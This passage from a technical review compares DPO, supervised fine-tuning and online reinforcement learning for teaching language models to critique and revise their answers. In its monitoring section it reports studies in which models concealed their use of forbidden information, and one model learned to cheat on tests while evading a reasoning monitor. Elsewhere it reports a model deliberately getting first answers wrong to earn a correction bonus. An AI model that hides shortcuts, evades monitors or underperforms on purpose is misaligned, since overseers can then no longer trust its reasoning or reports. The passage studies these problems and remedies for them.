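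The effect of a judge's self-preference on critique pairs depends on who wrote the critiques. If one model wrote both, as in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a preference for its own authorship cannot favour either, but a preference for familiar wording can. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. Such a judge would tend to choose the critique that the model was already more likely to write, and DPO would make the model even more likely to write critiques like it. If the judge compares its own critique with another model's, self-preference could reverse the label.

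A second judge from another developer provides a partial check. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore four critiques, with their revisions, for each of 200 prompts. It agreed with their usual judge on the best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. High agreement is evidence against a bias specific to one judge, but it cannot rule out a bias that both models share.

### Why training on reasoning may make monitoring harder

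A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, such as writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. Some researchers worry that training on the content of reasoning will make it less informative to a monitor. The argument runs as follows:

1. A monitor can detect bad behaviour from reasoning only if the text carries information about that behaviour.
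2. A judge that compares two pieces of reasoning sees the text but not the computation behind it.
3. An honest account can look worse than an incomplete one, for instance when the model has used a forbidden shortcut.
4. Preference training can therefore make the incomplete account more likely while the shortcut continues.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested this with DPO. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was told to solve algebra problems without using the solutions, which were in a "math book" in its prompt. For each of 3,000 training problems, the model wrote ten responses, and a reward model chose the best and worst to form a DPO pair. A second task asked the model to choose a pronoun without relying on gender stereotypes about professions.

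Even before DPO, the model's accuracy on the algebra problems was 18.1 points higher when it was given the solution than when it was given an unrelated one, but it admitted using the book only 1.6 points more often. The researchers compared the models before and after DPO across both tasks, two reward models and two ways of generating answers. In seven of the eight comparisons, DPO increased the influence of the forbidden information without a matching rise in admissions.

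The reward model could cause this even without training. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of 16 responses, accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. This is good evidence for the third premise in this setting, where the instructions put honest responses at a disadvantage. In an ordinary mathematical critique, the label usually rewards admitting an error, so the conflict may be much weaker.

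### Do outcome labels avoid the problem?

One reply to the second premise is to use outcome labels. No judge then scores the wording of the critique, so an honest admission is not directly penalised. But the label still determines which critique DPO makes more likely, so training will favour whatever wording helps the reviser, whether or not a person can learn much from it. Outcome labels also do not discourage shortcuts. In the algebra task, they would reward copying from the book with or without an admission.

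Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested both indirect and direct pressure. In the indirect case, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. The reward did not depend on what a monitor could see, but a judge's score for how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond. In the direct case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor, which then caught only 1.4% of the solutions that cheated. Direct pressure appears to have done more damage, although the two experiments used different models, tasks and measures.

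Their remedy rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For a question x, the model samples n pieces of reasoning z, each followed by an output o. The reward for pair i is

(1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log of the average of π(oᵢ | x, z) over all n pieces of reasoning]

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Reasoning scores well if the output is much more probable after it than after the alternatives. A χ² penalty keeps the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning close to those of the original model, which makes it costly to invent a private code.

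The method raised the share of cheating solutions caught from 1.4% to 37.4% when applied to the model that had learned to evade the monitor, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the χ² penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest solutions. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection only to 3.9%.

A critique can be informative in this sense without being accurate. One that wrongly gives the answer as 61 makes a revision ending in 61 easy to predict, so it could score well. It would still help a monitor predict what the model will do, but it would not tell a user what was wrong.

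Neither study trained a model on preference pairs of reflections. Ferreira and colleagues came closer, since their pairs contained written reasoning, but each text also included an answer that affected its score. A more direct test would start from first attempts that depended on a known cue, such as a solution in the prompt. Researchers could train one model on reflection pairs labelled by a judge and another on pairs labelled by outcome, and compare how often each model's reflections mention the cue. A third set of labels could follow Ferreira and colleagues' remedy. They removed the cue, checked whether the answer changed, and gave that result to the reward model. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks.

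## Preference pairs compared with imitation and online reinforcement learning

SFT gives a model good revisions to imitate, and preference training adds worse ones to avoid. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new attempts and revisions throughout training, and a program or another model scores them. The usual argument that fixed preference pairs cannot teach self-correction well has three premises:

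1. Developers collect the pairs before training, so the first attempts in them come from an older version of the model.
2. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, and skill at repairing the old mistakes does not carry over to the new ones. This problem is called *distribution shift*.
3. The loss can fall without the model learning to revise. The model may instead give its best answer first and then change little or nothing, which is *behaviour collapse*.

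The argument comes mainly from Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). Their main experiments compare SCoRe with prompting and two forms of SFT, but not with DPO, so applying their argument to preference pairs is an inference.

### What went wrong with imitation

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems and then revise its answers. They built two kinds of training set from the results. STaR keeps the revisions that corrected a wrong answer, and repeats the sampling and training three times. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separately sampled right answer to the same problem. The extended version of each set adds cases in which both answers are right.

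The table shows results on 500 test problems, in percentages. The repair and damage rates follow from the published shares of all problems.

| Training | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
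| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

The extended Pair-SFT model is the clearest case of behaviour collapse, because revision never turned a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. To check for distribution shift, the researchers tested the Pair-SFT model during training on a fixed set of the original model's first attempts and on its own current first attempts. It got slightly better at correcting the fixed set and worse at correcting its own attempts.

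Fresh samples alone did not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary online reinforcement learning to reward the second answer, both answers improved together, and the model soon stopped changing its first one. A model can earn the same reward by answering well the first time as by improving its answer later. The third premise therefore counts against any training that rewards only the final answer, whether it uses fixed pairs or online samples.

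### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer, y₂, and applies a strong KL penalty to the first answer, y₁. It maximises

average of r(y₂) − β₂ · KL(policy's first attempts ‖ reference model's first attempts)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A weaker penalty also applies to both answers. Because the first attempts can hardly change, the model has to earn more reward by revising better.

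The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α · [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] to the reward for the second, with α ideally above 1. If α = 2, the second answer's total reward is 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

A bonus like this can encourage a model to get its first answer wrong. Counting the first answer's reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, but two right answers earn only 2. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, tried a reward of 1.5 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 1 for any other right final answer. After 150 training steps, the model got only 18.6% of MATH500 problems right at first but 77.6% after revision, because it had learned to make mistakes on purpose. SCoRe's first answers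 improved instead, perhaps because it also rewards right first answers.

SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's. Better first answers account for 7.6 of those points and better revision for the other 2.6. SCoRe's advantage in revision came mainly from preserving correct answers. Of the 500 answers, it changed 7 from right to wrong, compared with 18 for Pair-SFT, and corrected 29, compared with 27.

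The results on code are better evidence for distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. With SCoRe, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, while with Pair-SFT it lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. Yet Pair-SFT had taught the model to repair another model's errors. When the task was to repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, the model trained with Pair-SFT scored 59.8%, close to the 60.6% reached with SCoRe.

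Each part of SCoRe seems to matter. The gain from revision on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 when STaR replaced online reinforcement learning in the second stage. Each drop amounts to only about ten problems.

### How much the mistakes change

The three-round experiment by Bao and colleagues, described earlier, is also relevant to the second premise. The table gives its full results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure is the percentage of a round's answers that a critic judged correctly, based on a majority vote over eight critiques.

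| Critic | First-round answers | Second-round answers | Third-round answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 25.1 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Second round | 31.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Third round | 30.6 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

The second and third critics both did best on answers from the round before their own. But all three did worst on the third-round answers, so those answers were probably harder to judge, and distribution shift does not explain all of the drop. The third critic judged them better than the earlier critics did, so the new data helped, but only about enough to offset the added difficulty. No critic judged its own round's answers correctly much more than 26% of the time.

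Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect in a Llama-3 model trained to judge its own answers. It recognised 87% of the wrong answers written by the version it started from, but only 76% of its own. This supports the second premise, although the model kept most of its skill when judging its own answers.

One response is to collect new data after each round. Bao and colleagues compared their own version of SCoRe with Critic-CoT, a method that imitates newly written critiques in each of three rounds. With DeepSeek-Math, average accuracy over four mathematics tests was 63.0% for SCoRe and 63.4% for Critic-CoT. With Qwen, it was 73.9% for SCoRe and 74.8% for Critic-CoT. Critic-CoT therefore did at least as well as this version of SCoRe, though the online method that Bao and colleagues proposed did better than both. ARIES also collects new preference pairs in each round, but its gains from revision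 grew in chat and shrank in mathematics.

A second reply is that single steps change less between model versions than whole solutions do. An old and a new model may both write "7 × 12 = 74" even if they never write the same full solution. Self-Fix Step-DPO uses pairs of single steps, but its correction stage added only about 0.2 points on MATH, which is weak support for this argument.

The third reply concerns coverage, meaning how well the old data represent what the new model does. DPSDP's guarantee holds for old data if the improved model does not reach any situation far more often than the reference model did. Suppose an error appears in 1% of the old failed attempts and 10% of the new ones. A set of 10,000 old pairs would still contain about 100 examples of it. If the error appeared in only one in a million old attempts, the set would probably contain none. A penalty like the one in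 SCoRe's first stage keeps first attempts within the range of the old data, but it also limits how much they can improve.

### Preference pairs can teach when to revise

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether preference pairs lead to behaviour collapse. They first used SFT to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer, judge its answer and revise it if it judged the answer wrong. They then trained it for one round with DPO. The first attempt was always part of the context, so the loss compared only what came after it. They used three kinds of pair:

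- **Repair pairs** follow a wrong first answer that the model has judged wrong. The chosen revision is right and the rejected one is wrong.
- **Keep pairs** follow a right first answer that the model has misjudged as wrong. The chosen revision still reaches the right answer and the rejected one does not.
- **Verdict pairs** favour a true judgement of the first answer over a false one.

The table shows the results on MATH in percentages, with rates calculated from the published shares.

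| Training | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.6 | 27.9 | 11.4 | 15.5 |
| Repair pairs | 24.9 | 29.1 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| Keep pairs | 24.2 | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Repair and keep pairs | 23.9 | 28.6 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| All three kinds | 23.3 | 29.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Repair pairs made the model more likely to change its answers, and keep pairs made it less likely to. When the researchers trained it on all three kinds of pairs, in proportions they had tuned, the repair rate rose and the damage rate fell. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model to revise more selectively, at least when they cover both right and wrong first answers.

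The results also depended on which model wrote the revisions for the SFT stage. When a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote them, the accuracy of first answers rose from 22.6% to 28.3%, but revision added only 2.2 points instead of 5.3. The trained model also classified only 37% of its right answers as correct, down from 64%.

### DPO and PPO from the same starting point

The most useful direct comparison is another experiment by Xiong and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 32,000 of its own sequences of answers, verdicts and revisions, then trained one version from this checkpoint with repeated rounds of DPO and another with PPO. Both methods used the correctness of the final answer as the training signal. OlympiadBench contains competition problems, and Minerva Math contains university-level science and mathematics problems.

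| Test | Training | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | SFT only | 72.6 | 77.2 | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| MATH500 | SFT, then DPO | 72.8 | 78.6 | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| MATH500 | SFT, then PPO | 75.8 | 80.2 | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| OlympiadBench | SFT only | 35.4 | 39.4 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| OlympiadBench | SFT, then DPO | 37.6 | 40.1 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| OlympiadBench | SFT, then PPO | 41.0 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
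| Minerva Math | SFT only | 23.2 | 28.7 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Minerva Math | SFT, then DPO | 26.8 | 34.6 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Minerva Math | SFT, then PPO | 34.0 | 38.4 | 7.7 | 2.1 |

On all three tests, PPO had the highest final accuracy, but DPO had a higher repair rate than PPO. PPO's lead in accuracy came from its first answers. After about 100 training steps, those answers kept improving while the gain from revision shrank, which looks like a mild form of behaviour collapse. Comparing repair rates may be slightly unfair to PPO, since the errors left after better first answers may be harder to repair.

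Xiong and colleagues suggest two reasons for PPO's higher accuracy. DPO turns right and wrong answers into preferences even though an exact reward is available, and it can learn only from problems with both good and bad responses. They could make pairs for only 40% to 60% of the problems when they used eight responses per problem.

Much of the final accuracy did not depend on self-correction. PPO training on single answers reached 79.4% on MATH500, only 0.8 points below PPO with revision. The difference on Minerva Math was larger, at 5.3 points.

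### Rewarding reflection with GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online method in which the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. If all eight responses get the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and it would also provide no pairs for DPO.

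*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to write better reflections. When the model fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the method rewards only the tokens in the reflection. The aim is to teach reflection in general rather than the answer to a particular task. The method needs an automatic check of success, and because it acts only on failures, it gives the model no practice in leaving correct answers unchanged.

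*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) alternates this kind of training with ordinary GRPO. It saves wrong answers to problems that the model solves between a third and two-thirds of the time. Every five training steps, the model explains what went wrong in some of these answers and tries again, and the update applies only to the explanation. During training, the success rate on saved errors rose from 8% to 19% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 15% to 32% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The prompt states that the earlier answer was wrong, so these rates measure how often the model repairs an error that has already been identified for it.

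*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses a related method for agents. It trains a model to write reflections as new standing instructions, and scores each set of instructions by how well the agent then does on the previous batch of tasks. This score is close to critique utility.

Critique-GRPO uses critiques to find better answers for the model to learn from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, developed it after finding that Qwen2.5-7B still failed 29% of its training problems on all four attempts after GRPO. The model corrected its answer on 7% of these problems when told the answer was wrong, and on 55% when given step-by-step critiques.

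When every response in a group is wrong, Critique-GRPO has the model revise them using critiques and adds some of the revisions to the group, preferring correct ones. The update treats each revision as a direct answer to the question. It also gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and it drops the KL penalty so the model can move further from the reference model.

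On eight reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 32.0% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 47.1% with Critique-GRPO. The best of five SFT methods, which imitated right answers and revisions, reached 35.7%. Qwen3-8B did about as well with its own critiques (68.1%) as with an outside model's (68.3%). These scores are for first answers, so they show that critiques can improve a model's reasoning but not that the model learned to revise. The comparison had no DPO baseline. In the ablations, adding critiques to GRPO without the KL penalty raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, and the extra weighting added another 3.1.

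Online training can also weaken a model's ability to reflect. *R³L* (2026) reports this problem in Critique-GRPO and prevents it by adding SFT on corrections that led to success. With this addition, a 7-billion-parameter model's second attempts beat its first in 74% of cases on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and in 37% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Comparisons with weaker evidence

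Li and colleagues list DPO as a baseline for ScRPO. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five mathematics tests for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 74.6 |
| SFT | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| DPO | 57.2 | 73.3 |
| GRPO | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| *Reflect, Retry, Reward* | 61.6 | 75.6 |
| ScRPO | 64.8 | 77.8 |

DPO made both models slightly worse on average, while all the online methods improved them. However, Li and colleagues took the SFT and DPO scores from an earlier paper that used the same models and datasets, and they do not describe either method as training on reflections, so the table is evidence about DPO in general for these models. Rewarding reflection alone did slightly worse than plain GRPO here.

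In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of SFT and DPO on critiques. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to critique how confident it was in its answers. SFT trained the model to imitate GPT-4o's critiques, while DPO used the same critiques as the chosen texts and the model's own as the rejected ones. They conclude that the two methods differ very little, so SFT is sufficient and takes less compute.

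Only part of their evidence can support this. On ComparisonQA, a set of factual questions, neither method changed the scores much, so the two would have looked similar anyway. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, one DPO row is identical to a ComparisonQA row. This must be an error, because the other StrategyQA percentages fit a test of 229 questions and this one does not. That leaves one usable comparison on StrategyQA, in which calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.226 to 0.179 with SFT and 0.181 with DPO. The SFT model answered 158 questions correctly and the DPO model 153. This is one close result with one model, and it concerns confidence rather than revision.

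### What repeated DPO costs

DPO's practical advantage is that it needs less computing power. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on right and wrong answers to 8,000 MATH problems, with new samples each round. They compared the resulting model with models that other groups had trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning.

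| Model | Average accuracy over five tests | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.0% | – |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2% | 4 A800 GPUs for about a day |
| SimpleRL-Zero (PPO) | 46.9% | 32 H100 GPUs for 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR (reinforcement learning) | 47.7% | 8 A100 GPUs for a day |

DPO used about a twelfth as much GPU time as SimpleRL-Zero, on slower chips, and about half as much as PURE-VR. Some of the gap between DPO and SimpleRL-Zero may therefore come from SimpleRL-Zero's set-up rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The three models had similar average scores, but DPO scored lower on MATH500, with 74.8% against 78.0% and 79.8% for the other two. It made up the difference on a competition set of 40 problems, where it solved 27 and the others each solved 24.

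This study applied DPO to answers and found no new self-reflection. The base model already sometimes wrote phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate", and DPO only made them more common. The gains also depended on the starting model. One round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four tests from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 26.5%. Tu and colleagues expect DPO's lack of exploration to limit it in longer training.

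### When theory favours a separate reward

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is limited in what it can represent. This result fits the experiments with checkable answers, where the reward is exact and a 7-billion-parameter model probably cannot revise perfectly. If the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same functions, but neither can represent the true reward, the two methods do equally well, and DPO on fresh pairs can outperform both.

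They also argue that DPO may need more data because its policy must choose each token according to how well the text is likely to turn out, while a reward model only has to score a finished text. For example, the value of writing "Wait" after a faulty multiplication depends on how often the model then finds the right product, and this is harder to learn than whether the final answer is 69.

Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified task with two tokens and d features, of which only k affect the reward for the first token. With n training pairs, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k · log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. Achieving this better rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute, and a practical one converges more slowly. They also trained GPT-2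 Large on safety preferences and found that reward models ranked texts better than DPO when data were scarce. They did not test critiques or revisions.

### Current practice

Since DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, open reasoning models have mostly learned long reflection through online reinforcement learning on checkable answers, or by imitating models trained that way. DeepSeek's researchers reported that self-correction emerged during reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues report that Qwen base models already correct themselves occasionally, and that plain reinforcement learning does not reliably improve this ability. The newest methods above, Critique-GRPO and R³L, therefore add critiques or imitation to online reinforcement learning.

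Developers still use preference pairs in other parts of training, as with Cohere's Command A and the small model Limite 1B, but neither model's report says that the pairs taught it to reflect. It is harder to tell how the strongest commercial models of 2026 learned to reflect, because most published comparisons use open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.
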